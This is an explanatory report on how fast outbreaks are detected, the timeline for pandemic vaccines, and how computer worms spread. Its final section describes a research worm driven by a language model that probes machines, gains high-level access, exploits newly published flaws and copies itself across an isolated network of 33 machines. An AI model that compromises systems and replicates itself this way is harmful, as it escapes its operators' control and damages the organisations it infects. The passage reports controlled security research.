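SARS led governments to revise the International Health Regulations. Since 2007 WHO's Director-General has been able to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", normally after consulting a committee of experts. A declaration alerts countries and comes with recommended measures, but WHO can't order any country to adopt them.

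The alarm over Ebola in West Africa came very late. A small boy in the Guinean village of Meliandou died of what was almost certainly Ebola in December 2013. In late January, a local health worker told district officials about a cluster of deaths, and investigators suspected cholera. A laboratory in France identified Ebola in March, and WHO reported the outbreak on 23 March 2014, with 49 cases. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in June that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after its first report, when there had been more than 1,700 cases. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed that senior WHO officials had worried in June 2014 that the affected countries might take a declaration as a hostile act. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,600 people.

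Covid-19 moved faster, and so did the first stages of the response. The earliest patient whose symptoms researchers have dated with much confidence fell ill in Wuhan around 10 December 2019. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar et al., 2021) estimates from the virus's genetic diversity that the first infection came between mid-October and mid-November. A Wuhan doctor reported a cluster of pneumonias on 27 December, and the city announced the outbreak on 31 December. By then laboratories had sequenced much of the virus's genome, but nobody published it until 11 January. China confirmed that the virus spread between people on 20 January and closed off Wuhan three days later. WHO's expert committee met that week and split over whether to advise declaring an emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, when there were nearly 8,000 confirmed cases. Britain announced its first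 lockdown 53 days later.

The Bundibugyo epidemic of 2026 reversed the pattern, with very slow detection followed by a very quick declaration. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) estimated when the outbreak began by simulating outbreaks and keeping those that reached an assumed number of deaths by 24 May. If 50 people had died by then, the virus probably passed from an animal to the first person around 19 February. If 200 had died, this probably happened around 29 January.

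Nobody outside the affected communities seems to have known about the outbreak at first. WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness in the mining district of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. Congo's health minister said the community had been slow to raise the alarm because people thought the disease was mystical. The laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, which does not detect Bundibugyo virus, and all came back negative. The laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus with other methods, and Congo declared an outbreak on 15 May. By then officials had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

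There may have been earlier chances to investigate more closely. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes four reports of Ebola-like illness in Congo, Burundi and South Sudan between 9 March and 22 April. The first tests were negative in three cases, and nobody published the results in the fourth. No one publicly identified a cause for any of the four. The illnesses may have been unrelated to the epidemic, and the paper notes that the region often has clusters of illness that go undiagnosed. Because such clusters are common, each new one is easy to dismiss.

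WHO took two days to decide that the Ebola epidemic was an emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced the decision on 17 May, and WHO described this as the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee. The 100-day target for a vaccine is counted from that declaration, according to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026).

| Epidemic | Earliest known or estimated case | Official report | WHO's alarm | Start to report | Report to alarm |
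|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 16 November 2002 | 11 February 2003 | 12 March 2003 | 87 days | 29 days |
| Ebola, West Africa | December 2013 | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | About 3 months | 138 days |
| Covid-19 | About 10 December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 3 weeks | 30 days |
| Ebola, Congo | Late January to February 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 85 to 106 days | 2 days |

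The start dates are not equally firm. The Congolese date comes from a model meant to account for undetected patients, while the SARS and Covid-19 dates are those of the earliest known patients. Using Pekar and colleagues' estimated start date for Covid-19 would lengthen its first delay to between about six and eleven weeks.

WHO's decision delay for Ebola fell from 138 days to 2, yet the Congolese epidemic became the second largest on record. It had 12,021 confirmed cases and 5,904 deaths by 26 November, according to the Straits Times' *Congo's Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*. Mooring and colleagues found no sign that the virus was unusually contagious. They attributed the high risk of a very large outbreak mainly to how large it already was when the laboratory confirmed it. In their simulations, with 70% of patients isolated from 24 May, the chance of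 10,000 or more cases by late August was 6% if the virus had begun to spread around 19 February and 42% if it had begun three weeks earlier.

Late detection is only part of the explanation. Fighting in Ituri also kept health teams away from patients, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment. Health workers also have to detect each new patient, even long after an outbreak has been declared. Six months after the declaration, allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reported that the number of laboratories able to diagnose the disease had grown from two to more than two dozen. But two thirds of confirmed deaths were happening in the community, a sign that health workers were still finding patients too late. Only 15% of new patients were already known to health workers as contacts of an earlier patient.

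The declaration did not produce a common response either. WHO advised countries not to restrict travel or trade. The United States announced temporary entry restrictions on 18 May, the day after the declaration (Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Notes from the Field*).

### Outbreaks that stayed small

Uganda confirmed its first case on the same day as Congo. A man who had come from Congo entered a private hospital on 11 May, staff took a sample that day, and a laboratory identified Bundibugyo virus on 15 May. Uganda sent out response teams, began screening at its borders and quarantined every contact it identified. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from a European society of infectious disease specialists, reports that the Ugandan outbreak ended on 27 August with 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. Congo had more than 5,500 cases by then. Uganda had the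 easier task, since it mostly dealt with travellers and their carers and had no war in the affected area. Its response still shows that a country can contain this virus without a vaccine if it finds the first patients within days.

Congo had contained an Ebola outbreak in Kasai province a few months earlier. It declared that outbreak on 4 September 2025, about two weeks after the first known patient entered hospital, and recorded 64 cases in total. The virus was the more common Zaire species, which the standard test detects and which has a licensed vaccine.

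Yugoslavia detected its 1972 smallpox outbreak late but still stopped it. A pilgrim returned to Kosovo from the Middle East in mid-February with a mild infection, and doctors, in a country that had not seen smallpox for about four decades, did not recognise the disease until mid-March. By then, a young teacher had infected 38 people and died in a Belgrade hospital without a correct diagnosis. After doctors identified the disease, the government sealed off villages, banned public gatherings and non-essential travel, and held about 10,000 possible contacts under guard in requisitioned hotels and other buildings. Health workers vaccinated about 18 million people, most of the population, within weeks. The outbreak ended after 175 cases and 35 deaths.

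Several things made this possible. A vaccine already existed, Yugoslavia could make it, and it often protects people even when given a few days after exposure. Many adults also kept some immunity from earlier vaccination. Smallpox patients infect few people before the rash appears, so health workers who knew what to look for could find them. The disease takes about two weeks to pass from one person to the next, which left time to organise. A month's delay in detection therefore allowed only two generations of infection, whereas a disease with a five-day generation time would have gone through six. The government could also impose measures that many countries would find hard to order or enforce.

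### Stopping influenza at its source

In 2005, two groups of modellers asked whether the world could stop an influenza pandemic where it began. The H5N1 strain of bird flu was infecting people in Southeast Asia, and the modellers feared it would adapt to spread between humans. Both groups' plans relied on antiviral drugs because no vaccine would be ready in time.

*Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia* (Ferguson et al., 2005) simulated 85 million people in and around Thailand. In the model, health workers gave the drug oseltamivir to patients and everyone who lived near them, while schools and workplaces closed. With a stockpile of 3 million courses, these measures could eliminate the virus if R₀ was below about 1.8. Responders had to discover the first cluster while only a few dozen people were infected. They then had to reach the people around each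 new patient, preferably within 48 hours, and treat at least 90% of them.

Longini and colleagues, in *Containing pandemic influenza at the source* (2005), simulated a rural population of 500,000. They found that targeted use of antivirals would probably contain a strain with an R₀ below 1.6, using between 100,000 and 1 million courses. The R₀ limit rose to 2.1 if people had already received a vaccine that partly matched the strain, and adding quarantine raised it to 2.4. The larger stockpile in the first model is the safer guide for planning because the outbreak could reach a big city before anyone noticed it. Roche, which makes oseltamivir, later gave WHO 3 million courses for containing a pandemic at its source.

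Detecting an outbreak in time turned out to be harder than building the stockpile. Ferguson and colleagues estimated a generation time of 2.6 days, so by the approximation used earlier, a strain with an R₀ of 1.8 doubles about every 2.3 days. Thirty infections become about 260 in a week and more than 2,000 in two weeks. In 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico. Fraser and colleagues estimated in *Pandemic Potential of a Strain of Influenza A (H1N1)* (2009) that its R₀ was about 1.4 to 1.6, within the range that both models had treated as containable. But they estimated that 23,000 people in Mexico had caught it by late April, when laboratories had only just identified it. WHO declared its first international emergency on 25 April and soon judged that containment was no longer feasible.

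### Looking for what nobody has thought to test for

An ordinary laboratory test looks for a stretch of genetic code that someone chose in advance. That is why the Bunia laboratory could report a negative result for a sample that contained the virus. In the Burundi cluster, one of the four that Bhadelia and colleagues describe, tests for more than 200 pathogens found nothing, and officials sent samples for metagenomic sequencing. This method reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software compares them with known organisms. It can reveal a virus that nobody suspected, including a new one. In Wuhan, a commercial laboratory used it to find a new coronavirus within about three days of receiving fluid from a patient's lungs.

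Sequencing samples from hospital patients still requires someone to fall seriously ill first. A pathogen that spreads for a week or more before causing symptoms will therefore spread for a long time before it is detected. Testing sewage can avoid this delay, because many infected people shed virus into it whether or not they feel ill. One treatment plant can serve a million people, and none of them has to visit a doctor to be covered. Technicians take regular samples and sequence them. Software sets aside the familiar material, which is nearly all of it, and flags fragments that resemble dangerous viruses or that become more common each week.

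The virus is hard to detect because it makes up a tiny part of what sewage contains. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) combined sequencing data from several studies with estimates of how many people were infected. When 1% of a population caught Covid-19 in a week, between one in four million and one in a few billion of the sequenced fragments came from the virus, depending on the study. Influenza fragments were generally rarer.

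Suppose an analyst needs 100 fragments of the virus to be confident, each fragment is 300 genetic letters long, and sequencing costs about $2 per billion letters, near the lowest commercial price. If one fragment in four million comes from the virus, a plant needs to sequence 400 million fragments a week, which costs roughly $240. If the share is one in 2.5 billion, it needs to sequence 250 billion, which costs roughly $150,000. Staff, transport and analysis are extra. If infections double every 3 days, about 1.25% of the population would have caught the virus by that week, or 12,500 people in a city of a million.

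This is far too late to contain an influenza pandemic at its source, but it could still warn cities the virus has barely reached. Finding the virus at a tenth of that level would take ten times as much sequencing and give 10 more days of warning. Getting results back 10 days sooner would give the same extra warning, so a monitoring network that posts its samples to a distant laboratory and waits two weeks may do better to spend its money on faster results than on more sequencing.

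Testing people who are especially likely to carry a new infection can also help. A CDC programme that tests volunteers arriving at American airports found one subvariant of the Covid-19 virus 43 days before any other report of it in the United States. Sewage from individual ships, aircraft and hospitals can also be tested, and a few infected people make up a much larger share of the people there than they would in a city.

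An earlier signal gives officials more time, but they may need some of it to work out what the signal means. In February 2022 routine tests of sewage in London found a poliovirus descended from the live vaccine that some countries still use. Tests in Britain find such viruses in most years, usually because a recently vaccinated traveller has shed the virus, and normally no outbreak follows. This time tests kept finding related viruses over the following months. Officials announced in June that the virus was probably spreading between people, and in August they offered a booster dose to every child in London aged one to nine. Nobody in the city developed paralysis.

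## Making and delivering a vaccine in 100 days

London's health officials could offer a polio booster quickly because the vaccine had existed for decades. For a new virus, scientists have to design a vaccine, manufacturers have to make it, and regulators have to decide whether it is safe and effective enough to use. Before Covid-19, these steps often took more than ten years.

### When the clock starts and stops

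In February 2021 Britain's prime minister challenged the G7 countries to get tests, treatments and vaccines to people faster in a future health crisis. An independent expert group led by Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, drew up a plan. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership's *100 Days Mission to respond to future pandemic threats* (2021) set three goals for the first 100 days of a pandemic threat: accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments, and vaccines ready for large-scale production. G7 leaders welcomed the plan that June.

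The organisations behind the mission count the 100 days from different moments. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, had already proposed 100 days from sequencing, when a laboratory has read the pathogen's genome. The Partnership chose the day WHO declares an international emergency. In *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, a report commissioned by CEPI, Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues (2026) count from the recognition that a pathogen could cause a pandemic, which has no official date. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's annual *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) refers sometimes to a threat being "declared" and sometimes to its identification.

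Counting from WHO's emergency declaration leaves out most of the decision delay. For Covid-19, the declaration came on 30 January 2020, 19 days after the genome appeared online. Infections that double every 3 days grow about 80-fold in that time. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to have completed a large trial, on 2 December 2020, which was 326 days after the genome appeared and 307 days after the declaration. For Ebola in West Africa, the gap was far longer. WHO declared an emergency 138 days after its first report, so a vaccine that met the Partnership's target would have arrived 238 days after that report.

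The 100-day count ends when a regulator has authorised the vaccine for emergency use and manufacturers are ready to produce it at scale. This can happen before anyone outside a trial has received a dose. The Partnership treated worldwide supply as a separate task that would begin after day 100.

### Where the 326 days went

| Step | Date in 2020 | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna settles its vaccine's design | 13 January | 2 |
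| Moderna ships the first trial doses | 24 February | 44 |
| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March | 65 |
| Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech begin large trials | 27 July | 198 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech report final results | 18 November | 312 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2 December | 326 |
| First injection outside a trial | 8 December | 332 |

Designing the vaccines took almost no time. A vaccine shows the immune system an antigen, a part of the pathogen that the body can learn to recognise. Moderna and BioNTech used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make the antigen. To target a new virus, a manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the production process. Research on SARS and MERS, which are also coronavirus diseases, had already shown which protein to use as the antigen.

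Scientists could do similar groundwork for other viruses before an outbreak. They would develop a prototype vaccine for at least one member of each virus family, test it in people to find a suitable dose and its common side effects, and adapt it when a relative of that virus appears. According to Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues, 40 virus families can infect humans. CEPI's projects cover 13 families. But even a licensed vaccine against a close relative may not be enough. In 2026 Congo had access to one against the Zaire species of Ebola but had no approved vaccine for the Bundibugyo species.

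Once the design is settled, developers have to make doses for trials. Moderna took about six weeks to make and ship its first batch. For a known virus, developers can save most of that time by having vaccine doses ready before an outbreak. In early 2025 Uganda began a trial of a vaccine against Sudan virus, another relative of Ebola, four days after declaring an outbreak, because doses and a trial plan were ready. The outbreak ended after 14 confirmed and probable cases, far too few to measure how well the vaccine worked.

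Trials took up most of 2020. Small trials first compared doses and looked for common side effects. Pfizer and BioNTech then enrolled about 44,000 volunteers, gave half the vaccine and half a placebo, and waited for people to catch the virus. Of the 170 volunteers who fell ill with it at least a week after their second injection, 162 had received the placebo and 8 had received the vaccine.

Some of this work could overlap or happen earlier. Hospitals can agree on a trial plan and train staff before an outbreak. Regulators can read results as they arrive, as Britain's did in 2020, and manufacturers can expand production during the trial. But volunteers had to wait three weeks between injections, and American regulators wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second, which takes about 81 days from the first injection. Moderna also needed 44 days to make and ship its first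 doses, so the total is about 125 days, even if every volunteer joins on the first day and no smaller trial comes first.

A 100-day vaccine would therefore need a different process. Developers could store trial doses in advance or use a single injection. Regulators could accept a shorter follow-up and rely more on what they had learned from the prototype. That would carry some risk, because serious side effects may appear only after many people have received a vaccine. The United States licensed the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq in 2023 but suspended the licence in August 2025 after serious adverse events, mostly in people over 65.

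The wait for infections is shorter when the virus is spreading faster. Suppose 20,000 volunteers receive a placebo and the trial needs 160 of them to fall ill. If 0.1% fall ill each week, this takes eight weeks, but if 1% do, it takes less than one. A trial in a country that has slowed the virus will therefore take longer to show whether the vaccine works. Regulators can sometimes avoid the wait by using a correlate of protection, such as an antibody level that predicts who will resist infection. Few correlates are widely accepted, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reported in January 2026 that there had been no new agreement on any in the previous year.

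Manufacturing at scale can start before the trial results arrive, but somebody then has to pay for doses that may prove useless. Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, abandoned both its Covid-19 candidates in January 2021. Having many independent developers helped because the world needed only some of them to succeed. Successes made up for failures much less in deployment, because one country's success did little for another that had no doses.

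### From authorisation to protection

Factories first make the vaccine in bulk. They then fill and seal sterile vials, and laboratories test each batch before it ships. The first Pfizer-BioNTech doses also had to be shipped and stored at about −70°C, which required special freezers. Governments can install freezers and train vaccinators in advance, but every dose must still go through a filling line and be injected.

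For a disease with an R₀ of 2.4, the deployment delay lasts until a perfect vaccine has reached 58% of the population. That takes 58 days from the first deliveries in a country that vaccinates 1% of its people a day, and 580 days in one that vaccinates 0.1% a day. If each person needs two doses, vaccinating 58% of the world's roughly 8 billion people takes more than 9 billion doses.

In Britain, half of adults had received one dose about 108 days after authorisation and both doses after six months. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a dose by the end of 2021, nearly 13 months after Britain's authorisation. WHO had set a target of vaccinating 40% of every country's population that year. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) attributes the failure to meet this and other global targets to vaccine shortfalls.

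Many countries were short of doses, although people worldwide had received about 9 billion by then, more than the roughly 6.3 billion needed to give two doses to 40% of the world's population. Many of the 9 billion came too late in the year for poorer countries to use before the deadline. Rich countries had also ordered early and bought more than their share. Covax, the programme meant to supply poorer countries, struggled to compete. Its founders had to build it during the emergency. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership counted 85 days from WHO's declaration to the creation of Covax's parent body, and another 41 before the fund to buy vaccines for poorer countries opened. The World Bank did not announce its $12 billion for vaccines until 257 days after the declaration.

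Much of this delay came from having separate buyers and regulators. In *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, health and defence officials recommended that authorisation by one trusted regulator trigger a shorter review elsewhere, with each country keeping the final decision. A single authority controlling all the world's doses could send them wherever they would save the most lives. But if it backed the wrong vaccine, there might be no other vaccine to use instead.

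Vaccines can save many people long before coverage reaches the threshold, particularly if those most likely to die get them first. CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year* reports a modelling estimate that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year. Meeting WHO's 40% coverage goal would have prevented about 600,000 more.

### What 226 days would have been worth

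CEPI commissioned modellers at Imperial College London to estimate what a faster COVID-19 vaccine would have achieved. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) started from an existing model of how the virus spread. The model was fitted to excess deaths (deaths above the number normally expected) in 180 countries, according to Immunization Economics' summary of the study, published under the same title (2024). The researchers then simulated the same pandemic with vaccines arriving within 100 days of the virus's identification. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* puts that arrival in April 2020.

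A vaccine available 226 days earlier would have averted 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, an average of more than a million for each month gained. Lower-middle-income countries would have accounted for 4.8 million of them.

When Barnsley and colleagues also simulated greater manufacturing capacity and stronger health systems, deaths averted rose to 11.01 million, according to VaccineNation's *Modelling study 100 days mission demands vaccine equity*. About a quarter of that total therefore depended on these improvements as well as an earlier vaccine. The researchers stressed the importance of fairer distribution between countries.

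The model was fitted to a pandemic in which school closures and people avoiding one another had already slowed the virus, so these estimates do not show that a vaccine could have stopped Covid-19 on its own. A government that expected a vaccine in April might also have imposed weaker restrictions or lifted them sooner, and then fewer deaths would have been averted. CEPI has an interest in a large figure because it raises money for the mission, although the study was peer-reviewed.

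### Slowing the epidemic until the vaccine arrives

If infections double every 3 days, they double about 33 times in 100 days. One infection would become about 11 billion, more than the number of people alive. The epidemic would run out of people to infect before day 100, and most of the people a vaccine could have protected would already have been infected. The problem is worse if the 100 days start at WHO's declaration, because nearly 8,000 Covid-19 cases had been confirmed by then, and at that pace they would have become 8 billion in about 60 days.

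Other measures therefore have to slow the spread first. Growth stays within a thousandfold only if the doubling time is at least 10 days. The table uses the earlier approximation to show how far transmission has to fall for a disease with an R₀ of 2.4 and a generation time of 6 days, assuming the measures begin at once and stay at the same strength.

| Vaccine ready after | Doubling time needed | Highest permissible R | Cut in transmission |
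|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 10 days | 1.42 | 41% |
| 200 days | 20 days | 1.21 | 50% |
| 326 days | 33 days | 1.13 | 53% |

The main advantage of a vaccine that takes 100 days rather than 326 is that people have to reduce their contacts for less than a third as long. The reduction needed is only slightly smaller. Many countries cut contacts by more than half in spring 2020, but far fewer could sustain that for most of a year.

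These figures cover only the time until the vaccine is ready. Suppose clinics then vaccinate 1% of the population a day. If the other measures stay in place and hold R at about 1.4, the coverage threshold is below 30%, which clinics would reach in about four weeks. Growth slows as coverage rises, so those four weeks would add about as much growth as two weeks at the rate before vaccination began. To keep total growth within a thousandfold, the doubling time before vaccination would have to be slightly over 11 days. If people abandon the other measures on day 100, the threshold returns to 58% and the doubling time to 3 days.

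Treatments could help while people wait for a vaccine, especially drugs that pharmacies already stock. In June 2020, 138 days after WHO's declaration, a British trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill Covid-19 patients. The trial had received its funding 98 days earlier. Nobody had to design the drug or build a factory for it, but it did not stop people from infecting one another.

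### How close the target is

In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research on treatments for its priority diseases fell by 63% in the 2023 financial year and by another 39% in 2024, to less than a quarter of the 2022 amount. In 2024 funding also fell by 34% for tests and by 8% for vaccines. The United States, the largest funder for ten of the 13 diseases tracked, made deep cuts in 2025, ending 22 mRNA projects worth up to $500 million and closing a network of research centres for antiviral drugs. No other government made up the lost funding.

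Few products are close to use. In the Secretariat's latest review, only one vaccine candidate had entered the final stage of trials, and it was for mpox, which was causing an outbreak at the time. None of the three candidate treatments for MERS was still in active development. Hantaan virus, which causes a severe fever with kidney failure, had no approved test, treatment or vaccine, and no candidate had reached human trials. By contrast, at least 18 vaccines for H5N1 bird flu had been approved somewhere in the world. But manufacturers grow many of them in hens' eggs, and the virus could disrupt the egg supply by killing poultry.

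There is only weak evidence for the Secretariat's claim that AI is cutting vaccine development from years to months. One of the Secretariat's examples is VaxSeer, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recommends which influenza strains to put in a vaccine. Its choices outperformed WHO's in nine of ten past seasons. A better-matched vaccine would protect more people, but it would not necessarily be ready sooner. AI has also helped researchers map surface proteins across the virus family that includes dengue and Zika, which could speed the design of prototype vaccines. CEPI is building a system to help choose vaccine candidates, but its benefits are only predicted so far.

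Nobody has yet shown that AI brought a new vaccine to authorisation sooner. For a virus like the one that causes Covid-19, faster antigen design could save at most two of the 326 days. AI could save more time if it produced well-tested prototypes before an outbreak or helped manufacturers avoid failed batches. It can't shorten the two months spent watching volunteers for side effects unless regulators trust its predictions enough to accept less follow-up.

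In August 2026 Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues also concluded that the target was not yet achievable. They interviewed 11 experts and ran an exercise in Kuala Lumpur in which health and defence officials decided how to prepare for a fictional outbreak. Both groups' first priority was money agreed in advance for research, trial doses and factories that would start work before a vaccine was proven. CEPI wants $3.6 billion for its next strategy and has secured $1.1 billion. The officials were less hopeful about sharing data on pathogens in near real time, which some thought unrealistic given the tensions between countries.

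They also warned that unfair distribution could slow detection. A country that expects to get a vaccine last has less reason to report an outbreak early. The pandemic agreement that WHO's member states adopted in May 2025 is meant to address this by linking the sharing of pathogen samples to access to the products made from them. When the Secretariat published its report eight months later, governments were still negotiating the terms of that link, and no country could sign the agreement until they finished.

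## How fast computer worms spread, with and without AI

Unlike a vaccine, a software patch costs almost nothing to copy, and millions of computers can download it on the same day. But worms are also nearly free to copy, and they spread without anyone having to install them.

### What sets a worm's speed

A worm's speed depends on how quickly each copy tries new targets, what share of those targets is vulnerable, and how long it takes to take over a vulnerable machine. If takeover is almost instant, the doubling time is about

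T₂ ≈ ln 2 / (s × v)

where s is the number of internet addresses each copy tries per second and v is the share of those addresses that belong to vulnerable machines.

Slammer and the 2001 worm Code Red both picked addresses more or less at random from about 4.3 billion. Slammer could infect the machine at roughly one address in 57,000. Its infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, so each copy must have tried about 4,700 addresses a second. Code Red had nearly five times as many potential victims, or one address in 12,000, but its infections took 37 minutes to double, so each copy tried only about four addresses a second.

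The formula fails when takeover is slow. Suppose a worm finds vulnerable machines easily but needs two days to take over each one, and each copy attacks one machine at a time. One infected machine becomes two after two days and four after four days, so the doubling time equals the takeover time. Finding targets faster would not make the worm spread faster. The AI worms that researchers have tested so far spread slowly mainly because each takeover takes a long time.

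The growth rate also determines how quickly defenders have to disconnect infected machines. Early in the outbreak, each machine infected with Slammer infected another about every 12 seconds. If administrators took an hour to disconnect it, it would infect about 300 others first (R ≈ 300), and stopping the spread would have required patching more than 99% of vulnerable machines. Without patching, administrators would have had to disconnect each infected machine within about 12 seconds on average to bring R below 1. For Code Red, they would have had about 53 minutes.

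### From the Morris worm to WannaCry

| Worm | Released | Doubling time | Machines infected | What stopped or slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 2 November 1988 | No reliable figure | Perhaps 6,000 | Administrators' fixes and disconnections |
| Code Red | 19 July 2001 | 37 minutes | 359,000 in under 14 hours | A stopping time set by its author |
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000, most within 10 minutes | Overloaded networks, then blocked traffic |
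| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | No reliable figure | More than 200,000 | A kill switch, after about seven hours |

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to spread widely across the internet. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is a guess, based on the assumption that the worm reached a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers then online. The worm kept reinfecting the same machines until they almost stopped working, so administrators noticed it within hours. By the next morning, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, were circulating fixes. Some institutions had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which made it harder for them to receive the fixes. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency had set up a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to similar incidents.

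Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that the company had patched a month earlier. A version released about a week before the main outbreak spread slowly because every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. The version released on 19 July did not have this mistake. Its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, Greenwich time, and flood the White House website with traffic. Officials avoided the attack by moving the website to another address. The worm began spreading again on 1 August.

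A patch for the flaw Slammer exploited had been available for six months when the worm began to spread. Its traffic put cash machines out of service and caused airlines to cancel flights, although the worm did not delete or steal anything. Network operators could block the traffic because it was easy to recognise, but by the time most of them did, the worm had infected nearly every machine it could reach.

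Microsoft released the patch that protected against WannaCry on 14 March 2017, 59 days before the worm appeared. The attack code had leaked from the US National Security Agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April. WannaCry encrypted the files on each computer and demanded a ransom. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), an accidental kill switch halted the attack after seven hours. Each copy checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped if it did. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address to track the worm, without knowing that this would stop it.

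Hutchins did not need anyone's permission, and his action worked for almost everyone at once because every copy of the worm checked the same address. Without that check, each organisation would have had to protect its own machines. If WannaCry began on one machine and infected 200,000 in those seven hours, the number of infected machines doubled every 24 minutes on average. The true doubling time was probably longer, because the attackers may have started the worm on many machines and some infections came later.

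None of these worms came close to the theoretical speed limit. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), Staniford, Moore and colleagues calculated how fast a worm could spread if its author already had a list of every vulnerable machine. In their simulation, a worm as small as Slammer infected 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. No person could respond that quickly, and defenders' computers probably couldn't warn one another in time, so only securing machines in advance would help.

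### Shai-Hulud

Fast worms that attack machines directly have become rarer as software has become more secure, but worms can also spread through the software that programmers share. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud appeared on npm, the largest public library of JavaScript packages, which are pieces of code that programmers build into their own products. It stole programmers' credentials and used them to add itself to other packages they maintained.

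GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the attack on 14 September. Researchers had identified about 40 infected packages by the 15th and 187 by the 16th. Some of that increase came from finding packages that the worm had infected earlier. On 23 September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported more than 500 infected packages in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*. GitHub removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

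A new version appeared in November. Within days it had infected nearly 800 packages and published stolen passwords and keys in more than 25,000 code repositories. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks thought a language model had probably helped write part of the September worm, but neither version needed a model to spread.

Unlike the defenders against Slammer and WannaCry, GitHub could delete an infected package from the library for everyone at once, but it could not delete copies that programmers had already downloaded or take back stolen passwords. Its response in September did not stop the second attack two months later.

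### An AI worm on a network of 33 machines

Slammer, WannaCry and Shai-Hulud followed instructions that people had written in advance. In a study published in June 2026, Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, tested whether the laboratory worm mentioned earlier could instead work out a separate attack for each machine. They built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, and gave them weaknesses that are common in company networks.

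The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of infection reached a seventh generation, with each generation copied from the one before.

The worm's doubling time of 1.6 days is about 16,000 times as long as that of Slammer and about 60 times as long as that of Code Red, both earlier worms. Gizmodo reports that the worm took about five days to infect half the machines because it had to examine each one for a way in. The researchers expect this time to shorten as devices run models more efficiently and models get better at finding flaws.

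In the experiment, each infected machine infected another about every 2.3 days. At that rate, a company that disconnected infected machines after one day on average would reduce R to about 0.4, and the worm would die out. But the company would have to notice the infections first. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm avoid detection, so a criminal's version might be harder to find.

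The Toronto worm would be much harder than Slammer to stop with a patch. One patch protected a machine against Slammer because every copy attacked the same flaw, but the Toronto worm could look for another weakness if one attack failed. Suppose each machine has five weaknesses that such a worm could use, and administrators fix each one with 90% probability. If the fixes are independent, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the machines end up with no weakness left, while 90% are protected against a worm that can use only one of the five. When R without any protection is 5, the coverage threshold is 80%, so the same patching would stop the single-flaw worm but not the AI worm.

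In an AFP interview published by The Standard, Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, said some of the weaknesses were things like a badly configured database or a password reused across several services. These aren't software flaws, and no software company can fix a reused password with a patch. Papernot also thought AI would make rarely used laptops and small businesses' computers worth attacking, because an attacker would no longer have to spend time on each one.

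The worm also exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training data ended. It read public warnings about the flaws during the experiment and worked out how to exploit them. Warnings that tell administrators what to patch can thus also help a worm attack organisations that take weeks or months to install patches.

The worm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so no AI company could have shut it down by closing an account. The model needed only one graphics processor, and the worm installed another copy of it on each infected machine that had a suitable one. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to a machine that had the model. The system therefore had no single centre, but defenders could have left many copies of the worm unable to plan new attacks by finding and disconnecting the machines that ran the model.

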